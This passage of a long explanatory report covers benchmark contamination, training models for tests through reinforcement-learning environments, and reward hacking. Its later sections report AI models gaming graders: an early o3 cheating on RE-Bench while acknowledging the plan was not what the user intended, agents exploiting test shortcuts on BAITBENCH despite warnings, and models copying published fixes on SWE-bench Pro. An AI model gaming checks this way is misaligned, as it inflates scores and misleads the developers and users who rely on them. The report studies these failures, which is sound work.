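The GSM8K result is harder to interpret because it has no equivalent check. GSM8K problems need a worked solution, and 600,000 exercises can teach a model a lot of arithmetic as well as how to lay out an answer. If newer models got their 19-point lead from similar exercises, they really were better at school mathematics. The experiment shows that older models could catch up with a modest amount of extra training, which is evidence against the newer models having a better general design.

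The method also assumes that practice has diminishing returns. Suppose a new model has already seen 500,000 exercises and an old one has seen none. If both then train on 600,000 more, the new model is still 500,000 ahead, so the comparison is fair only if those extra exercises no longer help much. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues acknowledge this assumption and point out that older models did catch up.

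Older models didn't fully catch up on some harder benchmarks. Newer models also led on five tests from a later public leaderboard, and practice on the original data shrank all five leads. The lead vanished on GPQA and MuSR, which the leaderboard's organisers had chosen partly because they thought the two tests were free of contamination. A significant lead remained on MMLU Pro, a harder version of MMLU with ten answer options, and on the hardest problems of a mathematics benchmark called MATH. Because the practice questions mostly had four options, the researchers cut MMLU Pro to four, and the remaining lead on that test fell from 2.4 to 1.6 points and was no longer significant. Poorly matched practice data and real improvement may each explain part of the leads that were left.

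The study is also relevant to *emergence*, the sudden appearance of an ability once models reach a certain size. Older models scored near chance on MMLU until their pretraining used about 10²² operations. After practice on 64,000 examples, they began to beat chance at about 6 × 10²⁰, roughly a seventeenth as many. Some of the apparent suddenness therefore arose because small models couldn't handle the test.

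### Do benchmarks agree after equal preparation?

If unequal training for the test task distorts rankings, benchmarks should agree more on how models rank once every model has been trained for each benchmark. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2025), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, tested this with 61 models and 24 benchmarks of language, common sense, science, mathematics and medicine. They fine-tuned each model separately on each benchmark's training examples, producing 1,464 fine-tuned models, and scored these on the test items.

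They measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which compares two rankings one pair of models at a time:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

Suppose four models rank A, B, C, D on one test and A, C, D, B on another. Of the six possible pairs of models, four are in the same order on both tests and two (B and C, B and D) are not. Tau is therefore (4 − 2) / 6, or about 0.33. Identical rankings have a tau of 1, and reversed rankings have a tau of −1.

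The average tau across all pairs of benchmarks rose from 0.52 before the models were given equal preparation to 0.76 after. Ignoring ties, two benchmarks on average ranked 24% of model pairs in opposite orders before the preparation and 12% after. Agreement improved for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks. Tau for the two mathematics tests rose from 0.55 to 0.84, so even tests of the same subject had often ranked models differently before the preparation. Counting differences within the margin of error as ties gave a similar improvement, from 0.58 to 0.77.

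Zhang and colleagues also asked how well a single number per model could account for all of its scores. If one underlying strength determined every score, a model that did better on one benchmark would do better on all the others by a predictable amount. They used principal component analysis to find the single factor that explains the most variation in scores across models and benchmarks. That factor explained 70% of the variation in ordinary scores and 86% after equal preparation. Among Qwen models alone, it explained 93%.

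The researchers call this strength a model's *potential*, and it rises with pretraining compute, partly because of the choice of models. Those with published training figures range from Pythia 70M to Llama 3 8B, which used more than 5,000 times as much compute. Any reasonable test should rank Llama 3 8B above Pythia 70M. It would be harder to get different tests to agree on models of nearly the same strength, which is what most buyers are choosing between.

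The result also depends on the choice of benchmarks. Most of the 24 are multiple-choice tests, so the result doesn't show that one factor would also account for scores on tasks like repairing software. Zhang and colleagues left out five benchmarks on which more than a fifth of the models, mostly very small ones, failed to improve with fine-tuning. This probably made equal preparation look somewhat better. They left out another because its ordinary ranking ran opposite to nearly all the others. Including it would have made the ordinary scores look even less consistent.

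Fine-tuning might also create agreement by erasing real differences. This seems to have happened in *Evaluating Federated Pre-Training* (2026), where models with only 16 million parameters differed clearly after pretraining but not after full fine-tuning. Zhang and colleagues have some evidence against this for their larger group. Before any fine-tuning, they ranked the base models by how well they predicted text written in 2025, after all the models had come out. This ranking agreed well with the benchmark rankings after fine-tuning, with an average tau of 0.78, so fine-tuning had apparently brought out differences that were already there. The same check failed for models that had already been instruction-tuned, where tau was only 0.51.

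### What should a comparison hold equal?

Developers can reply that the point of training is to make a model good at useful tasks. People want models that answer questions and solve mathematics problems, and a customer has no reason to care whether the skill came from clever design or a lot of practice. Choosing data also requires some idea of what it is for. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025), a study by researchers at Apple, argues that every method of selecting data has a target, even if its designers never state one.

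The Apple researchers explicitly targeted ten standard benchmarks by selecting web documents that resembled the benchmarks' training examples, after removing text that overlapped with the test sets. In experiments with more than 500 models, their method matched the scores of a strong existing selection method with a little under half the compute. But the models that did best on the ten benchmarks were weaker on a broader range of tasks. When the researchers targeted 39 other benchmarks instead, their models still scored at least as well on the original ten as models trained with existing methods. Preparing for a wide range of tests seems to build skills that carry over to other tests, although some of the benefit could come from question formats that the tests share.

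Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues accept most of the developers' case. They compare training for the kind of task on the test to training at altitude for the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City, which is 2,340 metres above sea level. Runners who had trained at altitude were better prepared. The organisers did not ban altitude training, and other athletes took it up. The researchers likewise propose giving every model practice at the task, because nobody can reliably detect or forbid such training.

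The disagreement is therefore mostly about what a score is for. A hospital that will use a model as delivered should look at its ordinary score, including any gains from practice, as long as the test resembles the hospital's work. A company that plans to fine-tune a model on its own documents should care more about how good the model will be after fine-tuning, and so should a researcher who wants to know whether a new training method beats an old one. Zhang and colleagues recommend reporting both kinds of result.

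Equal practice can also hide progress that customers would value. Llama 3 8B scored about as well as Llama 2 70B in the first study, so there was little improvement relative to training compute. But a model with a ninth of the parameters is much cheaper to run. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues conclude that equal practice makes recent progress look about six times smaller, but they measure progress per unit of pretraining compute.

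### Models trained to reason

The original studies mostly compared base models, although the first found the same pattern in 36 chat models. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (Wang and Heckel, 2026) extended the idea to models that developers had trained specifically to solve mathematics problems. Its method needs no separate training set. It first trains a model on one solved example, then on the test's questions without the answers. The model produces many answers to each question, and training rewards those that match its most common answer.

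In published results, the specially trained versions of one 7-billion-parameter Qwen model led the original by an average of 27 points. After all of them had practised in this way, the lead nearly disappeared. A small Llama base model had a published score of 0.6% on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, against 50.0% for a version with special training. After practice, they scored 40.5% and 46.3%. The base model could evidently learn to solve many of the problems from very little guidance.

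Wang and Heckel conclude that many reported gains in reasoning come from familiarity with the task. The evidence is suggestive, but other teams produced the published scores under their own test conditions, and Wang and Heckel limited answers to 3,072 tokens, which may have lowered the scores of models that reason at length. Training on the test's own questions could also fit a model to those questions, but when they trained on only half the questions, the scores on the two halves were almost the same.

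One group of models, DeepSeek-R1-Distill, kept its lead after all the models had been trained equally for the task. These models had earlier been trained on the answers of a much stronger model. Their lead is some reassurance that equal preparation leaves real differences between models visible.

Wang and Heckel also found a weakness in the original method. They fine-tuned one small model separately on 1,000 examples from each of several datasets, and its MATH500 accuracy varied by more than 16 points depending on the dataset. The ranking wouldn't change if every model's score moved by the same amount, but a dataset may suit some models better than others, and then the choice of dataset can affect which model ranks first.

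### Larger and closed models

The models in these experiments are small, with at most 14 billion parameters in Zhang and colleagues' study and 70 billion in the first. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *On Predicting the Post-training Potential of Pre-trained LLMs*, studied open models with up to a trillion parameters. They found that a base model's score on tests like MMLU was only weakly related to how well its instruction-tuned version answered open-ended medical questions. This fits the view that raw scores are a poor guide to potential. But the models came from different developers, who train them differently after pretraining, so some of the mismatch could have arisen at that stage.

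Li and colleagues got much better predictions by showing base models two answers to a question and checking whether the models assigned a higher probability to the better one. On instructions with many conditions, the correlation with later performance was 0.91. If this holds up, researchers may be able to estimate potential without fine-tuning every model, though they would still need access to the probabilities.

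Nobody has run the full comparison on the leading closed models. Outsiders can't give those models identical fine-tuning, because some companies restrict it, and they don't know how much related practice each model has already had. Many benchmarks also come without training data. Wang and Heckel's method avoids that problem for mathematics, but they say it is poorly suited to writing code, where the most common answer is not reliably correct. It is therefore still unknown how much of one leading system's advantage over another on SWE-bench and similar tests would remain if both had equal practice.

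## How did tests become training environments?

Companies rarely disclose how much they have trained their models for tests like SWE-bench, but the method for such training is public. It is reinforcement learning on tasks that a program can check, and an agent benchmark already contains everything required for it.

### Attempt, grade, adjust

To train a model on a software bug like those in SWE-bench, a developer has it attempt the repair several times, starting afresh each time. One attempt can take hundreds of steps, such as opening files, running commands and editing code. The grader scores only the result, giving it a 1 if the tests pass and a 0 if they don't. The developer then adjusts the model to make the steps in the better attempts more likely, and moves on to the next task.

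In a widely used method called GRPO, the size of the adjustment depends on how an attempt compares with the model's other attempts at the same task. Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026) give the formula in *Paying Less Generalization Tax*:

advantage = (score − mean score of the group) / standard deviation of the group's scores

If two of eight attempts pass, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each successful attempt gets an advantage of +1.73 and each failed one gets −0.58. Every step in an attempt gets the same advantage, so training also encourages the pointless steps in a successful attempt. Over many tasks, helpful steps appear more often in successful attempts, and the effects of pointless ones roughly cancel out.

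If all eight attempts pass or all eight fail, every score equals the mean and the model learns nothing. Tasks therefore have to be neither too easy nor too hard. For an article in Epoch AI's newsletter, Barber and Denain gathered views from 18 people at AI companies and the start-ups that supply them. Several wanted the model to succeed at least once in 64 or 128 attempts, and one suggested dropping a task once the model solves it about 70% of the time.

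### A benchmark is also a recipe

An RL environment gives a model a task to practise and a grader to score its attempts. In a SWE-bench item, the issue is the task, the copy of the project is the workspace, and the tests are the grader. An evaluation records the score in a table, whereas training uses it to adjust the model. Barber and Denain's first example of an environment is a code repository with a bug and failing tests, which they compare to SWE-bench Verified. A speaker from Prime Intellect, which runs a public hub for environments, told an AI Engineer conference in 2025 that adding tasks and rewards to a harness turns it into an environment. Contributions to the hub include benchmarks that people have adapted for RL.

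A published benchmark shows developers what a task looks like, what the model may see and how the task is graded. It often comes with the scripts used to build it. A developer can make thousands of similar tasks without using any of the test questions.

Pan, Wang and colleagues (2024) built a training environment modelled on SWE-bench, described in *Training Software Engineering Agents and Verifiers with SWE-Gym*. SWE-bench came with 19,008 training examples, but they had no working copy of the software in which a model could run code and check its answer. Pan and colleagues ran SWE-bench's own extraction script on 358 other Python projects and got 64,689 issues. The hard part was making old software run again, which took about 200 hours of human work for 11 projects and produced 2,438 usable tasks. None of the 11 projects is among the 12 in SWE-bench.

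They then had GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet attempt some of the tasks, kept 491 attempts that passed the tests, and fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on them. This raised the Qwen model's score on SWE-bench Verified from 7.0% to 20.6%. The model learned by imitating stronger models rather than through reinforcement learning, and the tests were used only to select the attempts it imitated. Many open projects use this method because it needs only one good attempt per task.

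The Qwen model learned, in part, to avoid getting stuck. Before training, it repeated the same action three times in a row on 29.4% of Verified items, and it did so less often afterwards. This helps anyone who runs the model in a similar harness, but it is a different skill from finding bugs.

### From thousands of tasks to a million

Later collections are far larger. According to *SWE-TRACE* (2026), SWE-smith has about 50,000 bug-fixing tasks, generated from working code in 128 projects. *daVinci-Env* (2026) describes OpenSWE, which has 45,300 tasks from 12,800 projects. *SWE-Universe* (2026) reports on the order of a million tasks. It also describes using its tasks for reinforcement learning, with the reward based on whether the model's code passed the tests. This training raised a Qwen model's score from about 32% to 42% on SWE-bench Multilingual, a version of the benchmark that covers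 more programming languages.

Training collections differ in how strictly they exclude benchmark material. *R2E-Gym* (2025) left out every project that appears in SWE-bench, which reduced its training set to 4,578 environments. OpenSWE removed the items in SWE-bench Verified, but that rule alone would still allow other issues from Django and the other benchmark projects. A model trained on those issues could become familiar with the projects' code, an effect Chen and colleagues measured by disguising the code.

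At this scale nobody reads each task. *SWE-rebench V2* (2026) describes automated checks that filter out vague or invalid tasks. Even SWE-bench Verified, which developers checked by hand, has many unfair tests, so the large training collections probably contain plenty too. Training on such tasks rewards a model for guessing what a faulty grader will accept.

More practice in the SWE-bench format doesn't always raise the score. *From Repositories to Training Environments* (2026) describes an experiment on a newer Qwen model that already resolved 65.8% of Verified items. The researchers fine-tuned six copies of the model, each on 11,000 attempts from a different open collection. Five copies got worse, scoring between 56.2% and 64.6%, and one improved to 68.8%. On SWE-bench Pro, all six did slightly worse than the original. Perhaps Qwen's developers had already given the model better practice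 of the same kind, or perhaps imitating another model's attempts disturbed what it had learned. The researchers were promoting a rival collection, so someone else needs to repeat the comparison.

Their own collection, RepoFactory, has a different kind of task. The model gets a written description of a software project and has to build the whole project. An AI agent prepares each task from an existing project and revises it to raise

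Q = A × C × S

where A is 1 if the grader gives full marks to the original project and none to the untouched workspace, and 0 otherwise. C measures how many of the project's functions depend on one another, and S grows with the amount of code and the number of outside packages it uses. The builders of training tasks are thus aiming at a proxy too, in this case for how much a model will learn. They tested S by training on tasks from different stages of revision. Tasks that the agent had revised over 12 rounds to raise S led to a score of 32.9% on NL2Repo-Bench, a benchmark of building whole projects, against 30.2% for tasks from the third round.

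### What can an overlap check rule out?

Terminal-Bench tests AI systems on work at the command line, where a user controls a computer by typing commands. In October 2026, *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* described 1,535 practice tasks packaged in the same format as Terminal-Bench's. Each has an instruction, a workspace, a reference solution, a hidden grader and settings for running it.

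AI agents built all of these tasks. One agent chose a kind of professional work to cover, others researched it and built a task, and an agent that hadn't helped build the task tried to solve it. One task was to calibrate data from a radio telescope. The builder had supplied a tool that did the calibration, so the solver only had to run it. The system removed that part of the tool and made the model write the calibration itself.

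DeepSeek's V4-Pro model made two attempts at each task, and the researchers fine-tuned Qwen3.5-27B on the 2,852 attempts that passed a quality filter. Qwen's score on Terminal-Bench 2.1 rose from 46.8% to 60.7%, a gain of about 12 of the 89 tasks. The paper lists about 20 other models, from more than a dozen projects, that researchers had trained on synthetic terminal tasks and then scored on Terminal-Bench.

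Before training, the researchers checked their tasks for overlap with 3,251 items from 12 benchmarks. A program compared the instructions and found no shared run of 13 words. It then selected the pairs with the most similar wording or symbols for each benchmark. A language model compared the full text of these 190 pairs and classified none of them as a copy or close paraphrase.

This is good evidence that nobody pasted test instructions into the training tasks, but weaker evidence that nobody added reworded versions. The program chose the 190 pairs, out of about 5 million possible, by the words and symbols they shared, so it could have missed a test item retold in quite different words. Spiesberger and colleagues found that filters of this general type miss nearly all reworded copies. The check also covered only the task descriptions, so it could not show whether Qwen's or DeepSeek's model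 had seen Terminal-Bench solutions in earlier training. If DeepSeek's model had, its attempts might have passed some of that knowledge on.

Even a perfect check would not show how much of the gain came from practice in the format. The model learned from attempts in a harness called Terminus2, and the researchers tested it on Terminal-Bench in the same harness. Some of the 14-point gain may reflect skill with Terminus2 that another model could learn just as quickly, as the older models did in the equal-preparation studies.

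### The trade in practice tasks

The leading AI companies and newer ones such as Cursor now buy practice tasks, though many also build environments themselves. Specialised start-ups sell environments, as do firms such as Mercor, Surge and Turing that used to supply mainly human-labelled data. Makers of workplace software have also started working with AI companies, and Barber and Denain think it likely that the software makers often help create tasks for their own products.

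These are the prices that Barber and Denain report, mostly from interviews with people who sell or buy environments:

| Item | Reported price |
|---|---|
| One task | usually $200 to $2,000, rarely $20,000 |
| Copy of an ordinary website | about $20,000 |
| Faithful copy of a complex product such as Slack | about $300,000 |
| Supply contract | often six or seven figures per quarter |
| Exclusive rights | about 4 to 5 times the non-exclusive price |

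A set of 500 tasks, the size of SWE-bench Verified, would cost between $100,000 and $1 million at $200 to $2,000 per task. The start-up Mechanize estimates that training on a single task uses about $2,400 of computing, so a badly made task can waste more money than it cost to buy.

The largest reported figure comes from a September 2025 report by The Information, cited by Barber and Denain, that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the following year. If Anthropic spent $1 billion entirely on tasks at the usual prices, it could buy between 500,000 and 5 million of them. That budget would still be small compared with OpenAI's projected bill for research computing in 2026, which was about $19 billion.

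It is harder to find out how many of these orders are meant to raise a benchmark score. An employee of one supplier said that requests for training environments outnumber requests for benchmarks by 10 or 20 to one, but a training environment can still copy a benchmark. Prime Intellect offers bounties for environments, including some based on prominent benchmarks. A founder told Barber and Denain that demand in coding had moved from simple tasks like those in SWE-bench Verified towards ones that include the issue trackers and editors programmers use. Others reported growing demand for environments that cover office work, such as filing expenses and updating customer records. Customers' needs could explain that growth, but so could existing benchmarks of office work.

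AI companies have a reason to keep their data orders secret, because these reveal what they are training for. Scale AI, whose researchers created SWE-bench Pro, was for years one of the largest suppliers of data to these companies, with revenue above $1.4 billion in 2024 according to the research firm SemiAnalysis. After Meta absorbed most of it, several of Meta's competitors largely stopped buying from Scale so that Meta wouldn't see what data they wanted most.

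Companies that sell training environments have an interest in saying that they work. In Sequoia Capital's *How RL Environments Are Built, and Why They're Your AI Moat*, Mercor's chief executive, Brendan Foody, presents an environment built with lawyers from leading firms. He claims large gains on specialised tasks from modest amounts of computing. Gains on the kind of task a customer has paid for don't show that a model has improved at anything else.

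### Does the practice carry over?

In Patel's interview *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research* (November 2025), Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs the AI company SSI, wondered how a model could do so well on difficult tests and still fix one bug by introducing a second, then fix the second by bringing back the first. One possible explanation, he said, is that researchers want good scores on release day and choose training tasks with the tests in mind, perhaps without meaning to. If models also generalise poorly from those tasks, their test scores will overstate how well they work in practice. He based this on what he had heard about AI companies and offered no data.

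Sutskever compared models to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and becomes one of the best. He and Patel agreed that a second student, who practises for only 100 hours and also does very well, would have the better career. That seems right, but mainly because someone who does so well after so little practice probably had more ability to begin with. The comparison doesn't show that practice harmed the first student or was useless for other work.

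Patel raised the possibility of adding environments that reward judgement and taste as well as contest results. *Scalable Environments Drive Generalizable Agents* (2026) similarly argues that developers should train agents in many environments with different rules, because adding tasks within one environment doesn't generally teach an agent to adapt to another.

Experiments with small models give Sutskever some support. In *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen models by reinforcement learning in one of five environments and tested them in all five. The environments were a shopping site, a question-answering task with search results, a crafting game, a simulated household and a grid world. Training carried over well to other tasks in the same environment. When the 7-billion-parameter model trained only on easy shopping tasks, its score on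 hard ones rose from 17.4 to 77.5.

The five versions of that model gained an average of about 41 points in the environment each had trained in, but only 3.4 points in the others. The effect on other environments varied widely. Training on search questions raised the shopping score from 28.6 to 47.1, while training in the grid world cut it to 10.3. Training on a mixture of environments gave better results overall, but this supports the case for broad training only to the extent that the gains extend to environments outside the mixture.

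In preliminary experiments, Liu and colleagues found that scores in unfamiliar environments fell as scores in the training environment rose. They then trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model in different environments to see which best preserved its other skills. The model did better in a simulated science laboratory after training on Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes around a grid, than after training in a simulated household, although the household was more realistic and its tasks were more like those in the laboratory.

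Liu and colleagues attribute this to Sokoban's longer plans and more detailed descriptions of each situation. They had only four environments, so the pattern could be a coincidence, but they also tested the effect of detail directly. When they added irrelevant details to the descriptions during training, performance in other environments improved. If the same holds for large models, a buyer who pays $300,000 for a faithful copy of Slack may be paying for realism that does little to improve a model's performance in other environments.

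*Gym-V* (2026) reports a similar split for visual tasks. For single-step tasks, training on a broad category improved performance on other categories, but training on a narrow one could hurt it. Training on one multi-step game rarely helped with another.

Larger models have shown more transfer. RepoFactory's model learned to build whole projects, and it also improved on three benchmarks of software repair and one of terminal work. The model trained on the 1,535 terminal tasks improved on four benchmarks of office work, customer service and other everyday services. These are the average gains in percentage points:

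| Training | On the practised kind of task | On other kinds |
|---|---|---|
| One small environment, 3-billion-parameter model (Xi and colleagues) | 50.7 | 3.3 |
| One small environment, 7-billion-parameter model (Xi and colleagues) | 41.5 | 3.4 |
| Building whole projects, 35-billion-parameter model (RepoFactory) | 22.6 | 4.9 |
| Terminal tasks from 25 professions, 27-billion-parameter model | 13.9 | 7.8 |

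The most varied training produced the most transfer, which fits Patel's suggestion, but the studies differ in other ways that could explain it. The last two models were larger and learned by imitating much stronger ones, so they may have picked up good general habits from them. Their "other" tests also involved fairly similar work with code and software tools. In the RepoFactory comparison, at least, imitating a strong model wasn't enough, because the six copies that mostly got worse had learned from the same one.

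On this evidence, narrow practice usually helps a little elsewhere and sometimes does harm, so both sides are partly right. A direct test of breadth would train one copy of a model on 10,000 tasks from a single environment and another copy on 10,000 tasks from hundreds of environments, then compare them on unfamiliar work. That work shouldn't come from a popular benchmark, because the model's developers may already have trained it for that benchmark.

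## What changes when a model is trained to raise its own score?

Reinforcement learning makes a model more likely to repeat whatever the grader accepts, whether or not the model did the task. A developer who tunes a system for SWE-bench knows what the benchmark is for, and an honest one would throw out a patch that passed only because it interfered with the tests. Reinforcement learning has no step that rejects such a patch.

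Suppose a model makes eight attempts at a repair and only one passes, by cheating. GRPO, which compares each attempt with the others at the same task, gives that attempt an advantage of +2.65, the same as it would give an honest success. Broken tasks make the problem worse. If the tests reject every correct solution, the model can pass only by cheating, so cheating is the only behaviour that training on that task can reinforce. Developers tend to drop tasks that a model never solves, but a broken task on which cheating occasionally works will get through that filter because it looks hard but possible.

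*Reward hacking* means getting a high score from the grader without doing the task as intended. A model can do this without planning to. OpenAI's models, for example, developed a habit of mentioning goblins and other mischievous creatures. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), a review by MIRI, a non-profit institute that studies the risks of advanced AI, summarises OpenAI's explanation. One of the company's graders happened to give higher scores to answers that mentioned such creatures, so models trained with that grader learned to mention them. OpenAI then fine-tuned new models on some of these models' answers, which passed the habit on.

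### The overoptimisation curve

The grader in the goblin case was a *reward model*, a model trained to predict which of two answers people would prefer. Developers use reward models because paying people to judge every answer during training would cost too much. In 2022, researchers at OpenAI measured what happens when a language model trains against a reward model for too long.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* required the true quality of a huge number of answers, so the researchers used a large reward model in place of people and treated its scores as the true reward. They trained smaller reward models to imitate it, using up to 90,000 comparisons. While training a language model to score well on one of these smaller models, they could track both that score and the large model's score.

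At first both rose. Later the measured reward kept rising while the true reward fell. For reinforcement learning, the true reward followed

true reward = d(a − b ln d)

where d is how far the model has moved from its starting point. More exactly, d is the square root of the KL divergence, a standard measure of how much the model's probabilities for different answers have changed. The constant a sets how fast the true reward rises at first, and b sets how strongly further training works against it. With a = 1 and b = 0.3, the formula gives these values:

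| Distance from the starting model (d) | True reward |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 |
| 5 | 2.6 |
| 10 | 3.1 |
| 20 | 2.0 |
| 28 | 0.0 |

The true reward peaks where the slope of its curve, a − b − b ln d, is zero, at d = e^(a/b − 1), or about 10.3. It falls back to zero at d = e^(a/b), or about 28. The second distance is e times the first whatever the constants, so a developer who went about 2.7 times as far as the best stopping point would lose the whole gain. The developer couldn't detect this loss from the measured reward, which would be higher than ever.

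Larger graders and more comparisons led to better true scores, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, a grader of any size learned almost nothing. The researchers also tried a common precaution, penalising the language model for moving away from its starting point. The penalty worked like stopping training early and did not raise the true score at a given distance from the starting point, although they warn that this result could depend on their settings.

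The mildest explanation, independent errors that follow a bell curve, cannot explain the fall in true reward, because such errors would only have made the gains smaller. So either the errors had a different distribution, or another Goodhart mechanism caused the fall.

Some newer methods train a model directly on pairs of answers, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the same rise and fall with these methods, using GPT-4's judgements as the true reward. The 2022 formula fitted well, but a simple quadratic in d fitted about equally well, so the curve's shape is better established than its exact equation.

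The 2022 study could not say neatly how the curve depends on the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, prove a limit for a simplified model in which the true quality of answers follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ:

gain ≤ σ × √(2 × min(K, ln(1 + 2pM)))

K is the largest KL divergence that the developer allows, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the chance that any given answer is relevant to the prompt. The second term arises because M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers, and the data doesn't distinguish among the rest. The best the model can do is choose the best relevant answer among those 2M, and the highest of many draws from a bell curve rises very slowly with the number of draws.

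If every answer is relevant (p = 1), the gain is limited to about 4.2σ with 3,000 comparisons and about 5.2σ with 300,000, so a hundred times as much data raises the limit by only about a quarter. Letting the model move further than the data supports cannot raise that limit, so Aouad and colleagues advise increasing K only as fast as the logarithm of the amount of data.

The experiments used a 70-billion-parameter reward model to stand in for the true reward and much smaller ones as graders, and the predicted pattern explained 97% to 99% of the variation in results. They tested picking the best of many answers and reweighting the starting model's answers, both of which are simpler than full reinforcement learning. The theorem also sets only a ceiling and doesn't predict how far the true reward will fall once training goes past it.

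These curves describe graders that learned people's preferences from examples, but the grader for a coding task is usually a fixed set of tests. If the tests accepted every good solution and rejected every bad one, a developer could train against them indefinitely without the true reward falling below its peak. In practice, the damage from training depends on what flaws the tests have and how often models exploit them.

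### How often do models cheat?

METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (June 2025) reported one of the first systematic counts of cheating by AI models. An early version of OpenAI's o3 cheated in 0.7% of its runs on HCAST, METR's collection of software tasks. On RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, it cheated more than 43 times as often, or in about 30% of runs or more. On one of those tasks, it eventually cheated in every run.

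METR offers several possible reasons for the difference. The RE-Bench tasks were harder, the harness was different, and the model could read the whole scoring program. The counts are probably too low, because METR looked for suspiciously high scores and also had a language model read the record of each run, and each method missed cases that the other found.

The cheating was not always due to a misunderstanding. After o3 produced one plan to cheat, METR asked it ten times whether the plan matched what the user intended, and it answered "no" every time. On some other tasks, it reliably answered that its actions were what the user wanted.

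Telling o3 not to cheat made little difference. METR tried several added instructions on one task, with 20 runs for each. According to figures that MIRI reprints, o3 planned to cheat in 16 of 20 runs with the original prompt and in 19 of 20 when told to use methods the designer probably intended. The increase could be chance, but the instruction didn't help. When the prompt presented the task as helping scientists with work that had real consequences, o3 still cheated in 14 of 20 runs.

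METR had also paid people to attempt its tasks, offering more money for better scores, and knew of only one case of similar cheating among them. People could cheat more easily in other ways, such as starting their clock late, and on rare occasions they did.

A year later, *BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026) introduced tasks designed to measure this. Each agent had to predict values from a table of data and could check its score on a public test set any number of times. In two of the three tasks, some public test items were closely related to training items, so an agent could look up part of an answer instead of predicting it. In the third, the labels were coin flips, so there was nothing to predict. A hidden test set contained no shortcuts, so a public score far above the hidden score showed that the public score was inflated.

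Two language models judged the runs and classified 57.1% of them as reward hacking. The rate was 82.5% and 72.5% on the two tasks with related items, but only 16.3% on the coin-flip task. Half of the runs included a warning against shortcuts of this kind:

| Agent | Rate without the warning | Rate with the warning |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.9% | 73.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 73.9% | 65.0% |
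| Gemini 3 Flash | 67.8% | 62.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 66.1% | 58.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 62.2% | 37.8% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 51.1% | 59.4% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 20.5% | 21.1% |
| All agents | 60.2% | 54.0% |

Kimi K2.5 has the lowest rates partly because more than half of its runs recorded no experiments. Among the runs that did, its rate was 46.8%.

The overall rate measures more than dishonesty, because the judges' instructions defined reward hacking broadly enough to include ordinary optimisation that ended in an inflated score. Without the warning, the agents' instructions forbade some uses of the test labels but otherwise told them to get the best score. A person in a data science competition might well use related items and consider it skilful. The runs with the warning are better evidence of misconduct, and agents still took the shortcut in more than half of them. An inflated score misleads people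 who read only the scores, whatever the motive behind it.

The rate at which agents took the shortcut fell from 70.7% with 100 rows of data to 47.9% with 100,000, though it did not fall on the task where the shortcut worked best. Prasad and colleagues suggest that larger datasets make the honest pattern easier to find. Holmström and Milgrom's model of effort would also predict fewer shortcuts when honest work is easier, because workers in the model raise the score in whatever way takes the least effort.

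### One model, three results

If a model cheats on a test item, the evaluator has to decide how to score that attempt. METR (2026) faced this choice when it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June. METR records how long skilled people need for a range of software tasks, then estimates the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, which it calls the model's *time horizon*. GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest rate of detected cheating of any public model METR had tested in this harness, and its estimated time horizon depended almost entirely on how METR scored those runs.

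| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure, METR's standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those runs out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | over 270 hours | not given |

The highest estimate is about 24 times the lowest, a difference of more than four doublings. The first method assumes the model would have failed every task it cheated on, and the last assumes it would have passed them all. Leaving the runs out removed all the data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate. The upper end of the resulting interval is more than five years of full-time work.

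METR considers none of the three a robust measurement. It relied instead on the long-term trend and other benchmark results from OpenAI to conclude that the model was not far ahead of its rivals. OpenAI's lawyers and communications staff had to approve METR's post, although METR says their review did not change its conclusions.

### Copied fixes on SWE-bench Pro

Cheating can also mislead the developer training the model. One weekend in 2026, a model that the AI company Poolside was training raised its score on SWE-bench Pro by about 20%, to around 64%, which would have put it first on the leaderboard, ahead of much larger models. Adams, Patankar and Martin (2026) write in *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking* that they became suspicious because the model had not improved in the same way on other benchmarks. They found that it had learned to copy the published fixes.

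The team closed the route the model had used, but the model found others. Some of its behaviour was hard to classify. On one Terminal-Bench task, it found a published program that solved a similar problem and drew on it without copying it directly. Programmers routinely do this, and Adams and colleagues point out that recognising a similar, already solved problem is an important skill. A grader that checks only the final result can't distinguish this from copying the answer.

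An audit at Cursor, a maker of AI coding tools, shows how much copying can raise a model's benchmark score. Jain reports that 63% of Claude Opus 4.8 Max's successful runs on SWE-bench Pro had retrieved the fix instead of working it out. When Cursor cut off access to the fixes, the model's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, and the score of Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, fell from 74.7% to 54.0%.

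The two results for Opus help with METR's problem of how to count cheating. If the model had been unable to solve any of the problems whose fixes it copied, its score should have fallen to about 32% once the loophole was closed. It fell only to 73.0%, so the model could apparently pass about three-quarters of them without looking up the answer, although it may have remembered some fixes from training. Counting every cheat as a success overstated what the model could do by 14 points, but counting them all as failures would have understated it by much more. The original score was also well above the roughly 76% that a perfect programmer should get, given the broken problems that OpenAI found in the benchmark. The share of copied problems that a model could pass without copying will differ for other models and tasks, so the only way to learn it is to close the loophole and rerun the test.

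### Does cheating spread to other behaviour?

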